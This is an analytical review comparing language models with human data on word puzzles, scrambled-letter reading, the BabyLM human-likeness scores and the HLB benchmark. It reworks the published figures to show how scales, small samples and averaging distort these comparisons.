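Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured how reasoning affects models' performance in the Spelling Bee, a puzzle in which players get seven letters and list words of at least four letters that use only those seven and include one compulsory letter. Letting Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 reason raised the share of its answers that were valid by 41 percentage points and the share of the solutions it found by 21. For the smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, the gains were 45 and 8 points. Reasoning therefore helped these models reject wrong words more than it helped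 them find right ones.

More reasoning sometimes makes models less accurate. A 14-billion-parameter model in the same study got worse as it was allowed to reason for longer, and *SubTokenTest* (2026) reports that accuracy on letter tasks rose and then fell as models reasoned for longer. In *SyntaxBench*, switching reasoning on lowered one model's accuracy at recognising palindromes by 6.6 points.

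### How people solve anagrams

Six different letters can be arranged in 720 orders, and people don't try them all. *Incorporation of prior knowledge and habits while solving anagrams* describes an experiment that tracked the order in which people looked at the letters. Participants looked at all six letters and most of the 30 possible two-letter sequences, but a smaller share of the 120 three-letter and 360 four-letter sequences. Their knowledge of which letter combinations are common in the language influenced where they looked.

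Letter order matters for the same reason, as a scramble that contains a familiar but wrong letter combination can mislead a solver. Psychologists also grade anagrams by the fewest letters a solver has to move. "Ulipt" becomes "tulip" with one move, while "lutpi" needs three. The 12 anagrams in *Catch that word* needed one to three moves, and participants had 30 seconds for each. Experiments since the 1950s have found that people solve anagrams of common words faster than those of rare ones.

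It seems to be an open question whether the age at which people learn a word affects how they solve anagrams, apart from the word's frequency. The nearest evidence comes from a task in which people name as many words as they can that begin with a given letter. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) found that people produced a word more often if it was frequent (a standardised effect of 0.34) and less often if they had learned it late (−0.18). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, showed nearly the same effects (0.37 and −0.19). But people also favoured words that resemble many others in spelling, while Claude favoured short words. Solving an anagram similarly requires finding a word from its letters, so age of acquisition may well matter there too.

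### Reading text with letters out of place

*Reading without spaces* takes an example from an eye-movement study by Keith Rayner and colleagues: "The boy cuold not slove the probelm so he aksed for help." The study found that people read such sentences fairly fluently, but their eyes rested longer on words and went back more often.

Swapping two neighbouring letters in a word disrupts reading more in some positions than in others. *Individual differences and the transposed letter effect during reading* cites a finding by Sarah White and colleagues that "rpoblem" and "problme" are more disruptive than "porblem" or "probelm", and that swaps at the start of a word are the most disruptive.

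Most of the models that Cao and colleagues tested also did better when the first and last letters were left unmoved. This resembles human reading, but keeping those letters in place leaves fewer to rearrange, so the result doesn't show that the outer letters have a special role for models. Swapping a single pair of letters at the start, middle or end of a word, as the eye-movement researchers did, would be a fairer test. GPT-4 recovered the text almost equally well under all three of Cao and colleagues' scrambling schemes, which is its largest difference from human readers.

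There is also evidence that models and people use different cues. *Word Form Matters* (2025) reports that models reconstruct scrambled words mainly from the letters, using particular attention components that behave much the same however badly the word is scrambled. People turn to the context when the letters aren't enough. Context is sometimes essential because some words, such as "from" and "form", have the same first and last letters and the same letters in between. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), accuracy at identifying such words was 99.7 per cent for "form" but 39.1 per cent for "spectre", which has the same letters as "sceptre".

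### Equal totals can hide opposite difficulties

Most comparisons with people only count who solves more. *TextGames* (2025), for example, reports that people solved 100 per cent of its easy anagram puzzles on the first attempt, 87.5 per cent of the medium ones and 57.1 per cent of the hard ones. Those figures equal 7 out of 8 and 4 out of 7, so the human sample may have been tiny. Even with a large sample, such totals can't show whether a model struggles with the same words as people do, as an invented example makes clear:

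| Word to recover | People, per cent solving it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| music | 90 | 80 | 20 |
| chair | 70 | 70 | 40 |
| tulip | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| gnome | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| Average | 55 | 55 | 55 |

Both models have the same average solve rate as people, but across the four words, Model A's solve rates correlate with people's at 0.97 and Model B's at −1.

*The Shared Word* (2026) compares models with people item by item on Dutch word puzzles that don't involve unscrambling. Each item had three human judgements. Aya Expanse 32B, an open model, solved 46.8 per cent of the items that all three people got right and 17.8 per cent of those that all three got wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, solved 72.5 per cent of the 43 items that all three people got wrong. A model can therefore do worse on the items people find hard and still solve far more of them than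 people do.

The Spelling Bee study is closer to unscrambling because the answers depend on letters. Tuck and Verma had success rates from 10,000 players for every word in 58 puzzles, 2,710 cases in all. They compared these rates with the words the models missed and found rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.42. They reported that 60 to 80 per cent of the variation was unexplained, but the squared correlations imply 82 to 92 per cent.

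Word length affected the models more than people. From four-letter words to words of seven or more letters, people's success fell by a factor of 1.3, while the models' fell by a factor of between 1.5 and 71. The models also missed some words that nearly everyone finds, such as "data", "papa" and "illicit". Tuck and Verma suggest that models give unusual letter patterns too low a probability.

The settings may be part of the cause. Of the 39 model configurations, 30 were versions of Qwen3, an open model family, and the researchers ran these with a penalty on repeating tokens. The penalty could suppress a word like "papa", or any word the model had already mentioned in its reasoning. But it can't explain every miss. The 39 configurations missed "data" in 93.8 per cent of 195 attempts, so they found it only 12 times. Even if all 12 came from Claude and GPT-5-mini, which ran without the penalty,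 those models missed it in 33 of their 45 attempts.

### A test that existing anagrams would allow

Tuck and Verma name anagrams as a task their method does not yet cover, and psychologists already have suitable material. For *Schoolbook Texts*, a study of motivation, researchers piloted 500 anagrams of five- and six-letter German nouns on 84 people. Each person worked on 200 anagrams, with 20 seconds for each, so about 34 people attempted each one. If half of them solved it, the sampling error on its solve rate would be about nine percentage points, small enough to tell easy anagrams from hard ones.

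Researchers could give the same anagrams to a model, many times each. With only one attempt per word, the model either solves the word or doesn't, so the rank correlation with people's solve rates can be at most √(3*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of words the model solves. For a model that solves half, that limit is 0.87. Repeated attempts give each word a solve rate that researchers can compare with the human one. They should then control for word frequency and length, as with reading times, and also for the number of letters to move.

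The anagrams should have only one solution, which rules out words like "lemon", whose letters also spell "melon". *The role of revelation in the revelation effect in episodic recognition* draws on published lists of single-solution anagrams in English.

The strongest current models might solve all 500, and a perfect score wouldn't show which words are harder for a model. In that case, researchers could compare the number of reasoning tokens the model produces before it finds each word with the time people take.

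## Why can one model score positive on one test and negative on another?

A model's surprisals can predict reading times well even if the model learned its words in a different order from children, because the reading test uses only the finished model, while the word-learning test uses how the model learned during training. A positive score on one and a negative score on the other can therefore both be right. But much of the disagreement in BabyLM's published results arises because the tests use different scales, some correlations come from a handful of words, and a different random start can change a score a lot.

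### The 2025 human-likeness scores

Charpentier and colleagues published two averages for each 2025 model, one for the human-likeness tests and one for the language tasks. The 2025 challenge had two text-only tracks, an Interaction track in which a larger model could give feedback during training, and a Multimodal track that added images.

| Track | Model | Human-likeness | Language tasks | Mean of the two |
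|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | CLASS-IT | 20.4 | 52.9 | 36.6 |
| Strict | Simple-Diffusion | 12.6 | 58.4 | 35.5 |
| Strict | GPT-2 baseline | 17.1 | 55.4 | 36.2 |
| Strict-Small | MoEP | 31.5 | 53.2 | 42.3 |
| Strict-Small | AMLM-Hard | 26.7 | 58.0 | 42.3 |
| Strict-Small | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 8.4 | 58.3 | 33.3 |
| Strict-Small | GPT-2 baseline | 19.8 | 49.1 | 34.5 |
| Interaction | BLM | 20.8 | 54.4 | 37.6 |
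| Multimodal | BitMar | −9.3 | 49.0 | 19.9 |

CLASS-IT is a small model fine-tuned to follow instructions. MoEP sends each token through a few of its many small sub-networks. BLM learned by writing stories that a larger model graded. BitMar stores its numbers at very low precision to run on small devices. The two AMLM models are variants of a masked model whose training more often hides the tokens it predicts poorly.

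The two AMLM variants differ by only 0.3 points on the language tasks but by 18.3 on human-likeness. AMLM-Hard-Decay won its track's award for language tasks but had the lowest human-likeness score of the 11 Strict-Small models that the organisers list.

The organisers' table gives only averages, but Kosmopoulou, Georgiou and colleagues (2025) published the separate scores behind two of them in *Masked Diffusion Language Models with Frequency-Informed Training*. Their Simple-Diffusion model is trained on texts with a varying share of the tokens hidden, and learns to restore them. They compare it with a strong baseline, one of the organisers' versions of GPT-BERT, the winning design from 2024.

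| Test | GPT-BERT baseline | Diffusion model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 6.3 | 7.4 | +1.1 |
| Invented adjectives | 41.2 | 49.6 | +8.4 |
| Invented verbs | 27.1 | 15.4 | −11.7 |
| Word learning | 22.3 | −22.0 | −44.3 |
| Plain average | 24.2 | 12.6 | −11.6 |

Both averages match the organisers' figures, so the 2025 human-likeness score was evidently the unweighted mean of these four tests. The diffusion model beat the baseline on two of the four but scored about half as high overall, almost entirely because of its word-learning score.

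The AMLM variants' mean scores over four tests differ by 18.3, which is a gap of 73 points in total. Published reading scores run from 0 to about 8, so at least 65 of those points must come from word learning and the invented-word tests. BitMar's four scores add up to about −37, and its reading score is very unlikely to be why the total is negative.

### Seven related models, test by test

Padovani and colleagues published every score for llamalogue, their model trained on conversations between children and carers, and for its six fine-tuned variants. Two variants learned to prefer a fitting reply to a random one. The other four were rewarded for the replies they wrote, for example for using the same words as a larger model's reply. The table shows the scores as published.

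| Test | llamalogue | Lowest of six variants | Highest of six variants | Organisers' baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, eye tracking | 3.88 | 1.16 | 3.73 | 9.08 |
| Reading, self-paced | 1.43 | 0.44 | 1.99 | 3.5 |
| Invented adjectives | 0.45 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 38.5 |
| Invented verbs | −0.03 | −0.19 | −0.01 | |
| Word learning | −79.6 | −80.1 | 0 | |
| BLiMP (grammar) | 56.05 | 55.10 | 56.36 | 72.16 |

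Padovani and colleagues describe the adjective and verb scores as near-zero or negative, far below the baseline's 38.5. For the adjectives, that is probably a mistake about units. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the baseline's 38.5 must be 0.385 multiplied by 100. The other figures in the row look like plain correlations, though the paper doesn't state their scale.

The best evidence that the verb scores are plain correlations is how small the correlations would otherwise be. If the scores were also multiplied by 100, all seven models would have correlations within 0.0019 of zero. Two unrelated sets of 50 numbers typically have a correlation about 0.1 away from zero, and it falls within 0.0019 of zero only about once in a hundred tries. The seven models share a base model, so their scores aren't independent, but even one correlation that small would be surprising. Plain correlations of −0.03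 and −0.19 would be ordinary.

On the baseline's scale, llamalogue therefore scored about 45 on adjectives, more than the baseline. Three of the variants also beat the baseline, with 41, 52 and 55, and the other three scored 16, 13 and 1. A model trained only on family conversation apparently matched people's choices between "-ity" and "-ness" better than one trained on the full BabyLM mixture, though it can get much of that score by learning the two easy endings, "-able" and "-ish". The team's description does hold for the verbs, where the converted scores range from −1 to −19.

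The organisers' table doesn't settle whether the adjective score is a fraction. It gives a human-likeness score of 7.0 to the variant whose reward was a larger model's rating of its replies. The team's own figures for that variant average −5.0 if its adjective score is a fraction and −18.4 if it isn't. Neither is close to 7.0, so the organisers probably scored the variant with a different version of the code or the model.

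### Scores with different scales

The reading score, a gain in explained variation, can't fall below zero, whereas the other three scores are correlations and can. (A gain could be negative too if researchers fitted the regressions on some sentences and tested them on others.)

The reading score also ignores direction. Suppose people read words faster when a model gives them higher surprisal, with a partial correlation of −0.22. Adding surprisal to the regression still explains more of the variation, because the regression gives it a negative weight. The score is 0.22 squared, or about 5%, the same as for a partial correlation of +0.22. The direction is probably right for most models, since many studies have found that people read words with higher surprisal more slowly, but it can't be determined from the score alone. A model can have a positive reading score and a negative word-learning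 score partly because only the word-learning score becomes negative when the relationship runs in the wrong direction.

Squaring also makes the reading scores look small next to the others. BabySteps, an entry on the 2026 leaderboard that Yang and colleagues reproduce, has a word-learning score of −15.10 and a human-likeness average of −3.72. Its reading score must therefore be about 7.66, which corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.28. There are two simple ways to put both tests on one scale:

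| BabySteps | Reading | Word learning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 7.66 | −15.10 | −3.72 |
| Both as correlations, times 100 | 27.7 | −15.1 | 6.3 |
| Both as shares of variation, keeping the minus sign | 7.7 | −2.3 | 2.7 |

The average is negative only on the published mix of scales. The conversions are approximate because the reading score combines several measures, but the sign changes regardless of the details. Whether BabySteps counts as like or unlike people overall therefore depends partly on how the organisers chose to express two correlations.

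*What is the Best Sequence Length for BABYLM?*, which trained small models on text cut into pieces of different lengths, uses another scale. Its 32 scores on the invented adjectives are all multiples of 0.5. Percentages of the test's 200 adjectives would fit that pattern, but correlations wouldn't, so the scores do seem to be accuracies, as the paper calls them. Guessing would give 50 on that scale, so the paper's many scores between 44 and 51 show no match with the human data. On the organisers' scale, a score of 49.6 is a correlation of about 0.5.

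The paper's best adjective score, 90, seems too high to be a measure of agreement with people. The best rule or analogy model that Hofmann and colleagues tested agreed with the majority on only 85 per cent of the adjectives, because people's choices between "-ive" and "-ous" are so close to random. The model that scored 90 also scored only 56.25 on BLiMP, where guessing gives 50. The paper may have defined the right answer as something other than the majority's choice.

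### Scores that depend on a few words

Most of the largest negative scores come from the word-learning test, where a correlation in 2025 could be based on as few as two or three words. The test's effect on the average is clear for llamalogue and the variant that learned from real children's replies. The table uses the baseline's scale.

| Test | llamalogue | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Reading (mean of two measures) | 2.7 | 2.5 |
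| Invented adjectives | 45 | 52 |
| Invented verbs | −3 | −1 |
| Word learning | −79.6 | 0 |
| Average | −8.7 | 13.4 |

The averages differ by 22 points, and word learning accounts for 20 of them. This isn't good evidence that fine-tuning made the model's vocabulary growth more childlike, because both word-learning scores came from at most five words and the variant shares all of its original training with llamalogue.

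A switch of this kind, from 0 to −73 on word learning, would be enough to explain the gap between the two AMLM variants without any change on the other tests. This explanation is only a guess. The invented-word tests could also have contributed, and the organisers credit AMLM's method with better scores on them.

High scores need as much scrutiny as low ones. Charpentier and colleagues note that MoEP, which won on human-likeness in Strict-Small, scored particularly high on word learning. If that score came from 200 words, it would be a remarkable exception to the usual finding that models learn words in a different order from children, but a score from four words would be meaningless. The findings paper doesn't give the number of words.

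The diffusion model's −22.0 and its baseline's 22.3 are less extreme, but each would have to be based on about 60 words to count as different from zero under the 2026 rule. With fewer words, the 44-point difference between them could be entirely due to chance.

In 2025, the organisers kept the word-learning test hidden until two weeks before the deadline, which probably left few teams time to adjust their training or checkpoints to give usable learning curves.

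### The luck of a random start

Training a model twice with the same method gives two slightly different models, because the starting weights and usually the order of the text are random. For most language tasks the difference is small. Kosmopoulou and colleagues trained one version of their model from five random starts, and its BLiMP score was 79.05 with a spread of only 0.28. But they found that scores on the invented adjectives varied widely between starts.

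They therefore tested a change to the training by comparing pairs of models with the same random start. Hiding rare tokens slightly more often than common ones raised the adjective score by 7.5 points on average, at least when they also gave the model the share of the text that was hidden. Comparing in pairs is sensible because it removes some of the luck from the difference, but the contest scores single models, and luck remains in each of those scores. The diffusion model's lead of 8.4 points over the baseline on this test could easily be luck.

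Scores on invented verbs are probably no more stable. Corkery and colleagues found that 20 copies of one past-tense network varied widely in how well they matched people's choices. The explanation is that copies can agree on the most likely form but disagree about the unlikely ones. This may also apply to language models, although that network learned from a list of verbs rather than from ordinary text.

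With many test items, none of this could turn a strong positive correlation into a strong negative one. But a model whose true correlation is about 0.05 can score positive on one run and negative on the next.

### Training choices that help one score and hurt another

Some disagreements would remain even with thousands of words and a hundred random starts, because the tests depend on different properties of a model. According to Meyer, the organisers' GPT-2 baseline for the 2026 Strict track scored 6.93 on reading and −11.58 on word learning. The word-learning score depends on the order in which a next-word model learns words, which is largely determined by word frequency. By the end of training the model has also learned which words fit which contexts, and the reading test uses these final probabilities to predict reading times. A more efficient training method may well improve the final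 probabilities without making the order of learning any more like a child's.

A model's score also depends on how researchers obtain its probabilities. GPT-BERT can work as a masked model or a next-word model. The organisers trained three versions, each with a different mix of masked and next-word training, and scored each version both ways. Each row of the table shows one trained network.

| Track | Next-word share of training, per cent | Human-likeness, scored as masked | Human-likeness, scored as next-word | Language tasks, scored as masked | Language tasks, scored as next-word |
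|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 93.75 | 22.5 | 26.5 | 62.0 | 60.2 |
| Strict | 50 | 24.2 | 23.2 | 62.7 | 60.1 |
| Strict | 6.25 | 18.5 | 23.8 | 63.0 | 57.8 |
| Strict-Small | 93.75 | 17.4 | 18.7 | 56.7 | 56.1 |
| Strict-Small | 50 | 13.4 | 16.6 | 57.3 | 54.3 |
| Strict-Small | 6.25 | 9.5 | 18.9 | 57.3 | 54.0 |

All six networks did better on the language tasks with masked scoring, but five of them had higher human-likeness scores with next-word scoring. In the last row, the choice of scoring method doubled the network's human-likeness score, even though its weights were the same.

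Next-word scoring's advantage can be only partly explained by the fact that people also read from left to right, and that part is small. Reading scores range from 0 to 8, so they can change an average of four tests by at most two points, but the gap in the last row is 9.4. Most of the gap must come from the invented-word and word-learning tests, where reading direction has no obvious importance.

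The length of the training texts also has mixed effects. The sequence-length study trained models of two designs on the 100-million-word corpus, cut into pieces of 64 to 8,192 tokens. The designs were OPT, a transformer much like GPT-2, and Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of going back to earlier tokens. When the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) grew with the length of the pieces, OPT's BLiMP score fell from 73.88 with 256-token pieces to 55.05 with 8,192-token pieces. But OPT fitted reading times best with the longest pieces, while Mamba fitted them best with the shortest.

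Training OPT on longer pieces of text improves its reading score but harms its grammar. The study attributes the gain to longer context, but the number of updates to the weights changed too. Each update used 64 pieces, whatever their length, so ten passes through the corpus gave about 400,000 updates for pieces of 64 tokens and about 3,100 for pieces of 8,192. The model that fitted readers best therefore received less than a hundredth as many updates as the model trained on 64-token pieces, and its grammar score suggests that it learned rather little. Steuer and colleagues also found that models that were worse at predicting text tended to fit reading times better, so undertraining might explain the result as well as longer context does.

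Fusco and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the same 10-million-word corpus with four tokenizers, changing only how words were split. No tokenizer was best at everything. The standard one, which merges frequent pairs of characters into longer tokens, did well on grammar. ParadigmFinder, which looks for meaningful parts of words, came closest to children's order of learning. A tokenizer based on syllables did well at keeping track of things mentioned earlier in a text.

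A tokenizer could directly affect word learning, because the model must make three correct predictions for a word split into three pieces but only one for a word kept whole. The pieces also have their own frequencies, so a rare word made of common pieces may start with a lower surprisal than a rare word that has its own token. But as with the other results from 2025, it's unclear how many words the word-learning result is based on. The grammar result agrees with other 2025 entries, where this standard method also usually gave the best grammar scores.

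Across all the 2025 entries, Charpentier and colleagues found a positive correlation between the language-task average and the human-likeness average, except in the Strict-Small track. Among the 11 models they list for each text-only track, the correlation was 0.49 in Strict and −0.41 in Strict-Small.

These correlations are weak evidence for a real difference between the tracks. With 11 independent models, a correlation has to reach about 0.52 to pass even the lenient test that BabyLM applies to word learning. The models also aren't independent, because six of the 11 rows in each track are the three GPT-BERT networks scored twice. In Strict-Small, the negative correlation depends heavily on AMLM-Hard-Decay and MoEP, which have the lowest and highest human-likeness scores on the list.

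### Scores that change during training

The organisers used the teams' checkpoints to track scores on most of the tests during training. BLiMP scores rose steadily, but scores on the invented verbs stayed flat for the first 10 to 50 million words and then began to rise. The organisers suggest that the models may at first memorise forms or extend patterns too freely, before they start to generalise properly.

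In the Strict-Small track, a flat stretch of that length may take up between a tenth and half of a model's training, because the model sees at most 100 million words, counting repeats. In Strict, the other text-only track, a model can see a billion words, so the share is 1 to 5 per cent. A low verb score in Strict-Small may therefore mean only that training stopped soon after the score started to rise.

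In contrast, the past-tense networks in Corkery and colleagues' study matched people's choices better after a short training than after a long one. The two results are compatible because those networks were trained only on verbs and their past tenses, while a BabyLM model has to learn from ordinary text that verbs have past tenses at all. But together they make it risky to assume that a human-likeness score rises with training.

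The adjective scores, like the reading scores, were not strongly related to the amount of training. Word learning can't be plotted against the amount of training in the same way, because each model gets a single score computed from all its checkpoints. A model's human-likeness average therefore combines three scores measured at the end of training with one that depends on checkpoints throughout training.

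### What an average does to these differences

Suppose Model C scores 5 on reading, 40 on adjectives, 10 on verbs and −80 on word learning, while Model D scores weakly on all four. Model C's numbers are invented, but llamalogue's are fairly similar.

| Test | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 5 | 1 |
| Invented adjectives | 40 | 5 |
| Invented verbs | 10 | 2 |
| Word learning | −80 | 0 |
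| Average | −6.25 | 2 |

Model C scores higher than Model D on three of the four tests, but its average is lower, and negative. If the −80 came from four words, those four words made the average negative. Without the word-learning test, Model C would average 18.3 and Model D 2.7.

A plain average gives the most influence to the test whose scores vary most. Reading could contribute at most two points to a 2025 average, while word learning could subtract 20. Word learning was also the least reliable of the four tests, at least for models whose learning curves mostly failed to fit, so the noisiest scores often had the most influence.

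Organisers could easily limit this problem by reporting the median, the middle value when the scores are in order, which is 7.5 for Model C and 1.5 for Model D. They could also rank the models on each test and average the ranks, or divide each score by the highest score the human data would allow. The simplest solution is to print the separate scores next to the average, along with the number of words each score is based on.

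### Two tests instead of four

The 2026 human-likeness score leaves out the invented-word tests and averages reading and word learning. It counts for two-ninths of the overall score, down from half of the headline average in 2025. The weight of each human-likeness test has barely changed, from one-eighth to one-ninth.

The invented-word tests had supplied most of the positive points. For the GPT-BERT baseline in the comparison with the diffusion model, they contributed 68 of the 97 points in the total. Dropping them can therefore turn a positive average negative with no change to the model:

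| Model | Average of four tests (2025) | Average of reading and word learning only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT baseline | 24.2 | 14.3 |
| Diffusion model | 12.6 | −7.3 |

The published scores of the organisers' GPT-2 baselines show the same fall. The 2025 baselines scored 17.1 in Strict and 19.8 in Strict-Small. The 2026 baselines, with the same design and nearly the same training settings, average −2.3 and −3.3. Anyone comparing the two years would think the model had become much less human-like.

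The test for statistical significance in the 2026 word-learning score removes the most extreme values, such as llamalogue's −79.6, but it has a side effect. Nine out of ten entries in Yang and colleagues' list score zero on word learning, so their human-likeness score is just half their reading score and doesn't reflect how they learned words.

The other side effect is that scores jump at the threshold. With about 120 usable words, a correlation of −0.151 passes the significance test and gives a model a word-learning score of −15.1, while −0.149 fails it and gives a score of zero. BabySteps scored −15.10. It had the best language-task average of the ten models, 53.59, but came eighth overall with 40.86. If its correlation had missed the threshold, its overall score would have been about 42.5, above the first-place model's 42.25.

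## What can a match with human data show about how a model works?

A match alone shows only that a model's results resemble people's, and a very different process could produce similar results. A match is better evidence of a shared process when a model that worked differently would probably have failed the test, and better still when researchers change the model and correctly predict how the match will change. A mismatch is also ambiguous, because the scoring may be at fault.

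### From similar results to a shared process

In *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest and Martin (2023) used formal logic to write out claims from published comparisons of neural networks with people. A common pattern is to assume that a model does what people do if its results correlate with human data, then conclude from such a correlation that a particular model does what people do.

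The steps are valid, but the first premise, that a model does what people do if its results correlate with theirs, is wrong. Guest and Martin think that nobody explicitly believes it. Systems built quite differently can turn the same inputs into the same outputs, which philosophers call multiple realizability. The reverse is reasonable, that if a model does what people do, its results will correlate with theirs. But then the correlation doesn't prove that the model does what people do, just as a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, since a burst pipe would also wet it. Concluding that it does is the mistake logicians call affirming the consequent.

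Scientific evidence rarely amounts to proof, so a match can still be evidence that a model works as people do. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 100 work as people do, and 90 of those 100 pass a test. If 60 per cent of the other 900 also pass, perhaps because knowing word frequency is enough, then 630 models pass and only 90 of them (14 per cent) work as people do. If only 5 per cent of the others pass, 90 of the 135 models that pass (67 per cent) work as people do. The strength of the evidence therefore depends mostly on how easily a model that works differently could match the human data.

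Two different processes can give the same results on an easy test. For example, to turn "The boy is tired" into "Is the boy tired?", a learner could move the first "is" to the front or move the main clause's "is". Both rules work for every sentence of this kind. They give different results on "The boy who is reading is tired", where the first rule produces the ungrammatical "Is the boy who reading is tired?" A model with a perfect score on simple sentences could be using either rule.

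*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving most weight to the cases on which rival theories disagree. A high average score can hide failure on those cases. The invented adjectives ending in "-able" and "-ish" could not show whether a model used rules or analogy, because both predicted the same noun for each adjective.

### Shared causes

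A match can also arise because people and the model both respond to a third variable, most often word frequency. As with the age ratings, frequency alone would produce a correlation equal to the product of its correlations with the two measures. If frequency correlates at −0.7 with surprisal and −0.5 with reading time, it would produce a correlation of 0.35 between them. Controlling for frequency removes this effect only to the extent that the word counts are accurate.

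Word frequency can also hide a model's knowledge of grammar. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) compares the probabilities GPT-2 gives to "Snails died the old" and "The ancient crustaceans expired". The ungrammatical string has a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical one about 2⁻⁵⁵, so the first is about 64 times more probable, because its words are more common.

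Minimal pairs such as "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is" avoid this, because only the verb differs. Experimenters can control for the different frequencies of "is" and "are" by also testing both verbs after "The key to the cabinet", where "is" is correct. If the model's preference changes with the subject, the frequency of the verb can't explain it.

### When the mismatch comes from the scoring

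If a model that works as people do must match human data, then a mismatch shows that the model works differently, provided the researchers have measured both the model and the people correctly. When a model fails a test, we can't tell from the test alone whether the fault is in the model or the scoring method. For example, word-learning scores near −80 that were based on at most five words were a fault of the scoring. Much of the gap between the masked and next-word scores of a single GPT-BERT network was probably a fault of the scoring too.

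For Shah and colleagues, a match or mismatch is never a property of the model alone, because it depends on the linking hypothesis. They compare four common ones:

| What researchers take from the model | What they compare it with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between its internal representations of words | Similarity or typicality ratings, response times | The result depends on the layer and the distance measure, and many commercial models hide their representations |
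| Surprisal | Reading and response times | Models differ widely, and an intermediate layer may fit better than the last |
| Answers to a prompt | Participants' answers | Small changes of wording matter, and some models tend to say yes |
| Length of the reasoning before an answer | Response times or effort | The model may have settled on its answer before it writes out any reasoning |

The last row is a reason for caution in comparing the length of a model's reasoning with the time people take to solve an anagram. A long chain of reasoning may reflect the format the model has learned to produce rather than the difficulty of the puzzle. Shah and colleagues recommend using several of these links where possible, since a match that appears under only one of them is fragile.

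### Simple baselines and noise ceilings

A baseline is a deliberately simple program given the same test. If it matches people as well as the language model does, the match is no evidence for anything that only the language model has. Futrell and Mahowald cite such a check on BLiMP, a grammar test, where an n-gram model did fairly well on some parts, though not as well as a neural model. In "The keys to the cabinet are", an n-gram model that uses fewer than four preceding words can't use "keys" to predict "are", and longer n-gram models also fail when enough words separate the two.

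The simple models may even predict reading times best, as *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-2 matched eye movements best when it could use only the preceding word. A good fit to reading times for ordinary prose is therefore poor evidence that a model analyses sentences as readers do.

Success on the agreement test isn't quite evidence that a model is human-like. GPT-2 prefers the right verb in nearly all the cases that Futrell and Mahowald report, while people asked to produce the verb get 85 per cent right. Systems that work in different ways can all get the right answer, but they are less likely to make the same mistakes, so shared errors are usually more informative than shared successes.

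How close a model comes to the noise ceiling can depend on which human figure is used. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, point out that the usual human baseline on BLiMP comes from 20 paid raters who each judged 335 sentence pairs. A single rater chose the intended sentence about 90 per cent of the time, while pooling the raters' choices gives 96 per cent. The best BabyLM entry, GPT-BERT, scores 86 per cent after training on 100 million words, about 4 points below a single rater and 10 points below the pooled raters.

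Pooling answers helps because it cancels individual mistakes. If three raters are each right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97 per cent of the time. With 20 such raters, the majority would almost never be wrong. The pooled figure is only 96 per cent, which suggests that people make mistakes on some of the same sentences or disagree with a few of the official answers.

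The individual figure is the right one for judging whether a model could pass for one speaker, but the pooled figure is better for judging whether it has the grammar that speakers share. The model looks considerably less human on the pooled figure.

### HLB: comparing whole distributions of answers

Most tests described so far produce a correlation. *HLB* (Duan, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how closely a model's distribution of answers matches people's. It adapts ten psycholinguistic experiments, two each on sound, words, sentence structure, meaning and discourse. One asks whether an invented name such as "Pelcra" or "Pelcrad" belongs to a man or a woman. Others test how people interpret implausible sentences, or whether they notice a false presupposition in a question.

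The researchers recruited 2,205 people and kept 1,905 after removing careless participants and non-native speakers. Each person did a single trial of each experiment, so that earlier trials couldn't influence later ones. Each of 20 language models answered every item 100 times, each time in a separate run.

For each item the score compares the human distribution of answers, *P*, with the model's, *Q*, by way of their average, *M*:

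$$\text{score} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel M) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \parallel M)\right]$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of revision Levy used in his argument for surprisal. The part after the minus sign is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 when two distributions are identical to 1 when they have no answers in common.

The Llama models from Meta scored significantly higher than those from OpenAI and Mistral. Newer models were not reliably more human-like. GPT-4o did no better than GPT-3.5, and one version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored below a version two releases older. All the models ran at their default settings, which affected the scores because a model with a low temperature, and so little randomness, repeats one answer to questions that people answer differently. Part of a model's score may therefore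 reflect the default temperature its developer chose.

The largest gap came in an experiment on priming, the tendency to understand an ambiguous word in a sense encountered recently. After a sentence that used "post" to mean a job, 20 per cent of people gave a job-related association for "post", compared with 18 per cent after a sentence that used a synonym instead. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 52 and 38 per cent.

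The example also shows a weakness of the score. In the table, each answer counts as job-related or not, the score is the average over the two conditions, and the last two models are invented.

| | Job sense after "post", per cent | Job sense after a synonym, per cent | Priming effect, points | Similarity to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 18 | 2 | |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52 | 38 | 14 | 0.94 |
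| Model with no priming | 19 | 19 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Model with human-sized priming | 42 | 40 | 2 | 0.96 |

The model with no priming at all gets a nearly perfect score, because the score measures how well the overall percentages match, and the experiment was about the difference between them. Llama scores 0.94 even though its effect is seven times too large. Duan and colleagues scored item by item, so their own figures will differ.

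The human effect is also uncertain. Even with all 1,905 participants split evenly between these two conditions, the sampling error on the difference would be about 1.8 points, nearly as large as the effect. It is clear enough that Llama shows more priming than people, but this experiment can't establish that people show any priming.

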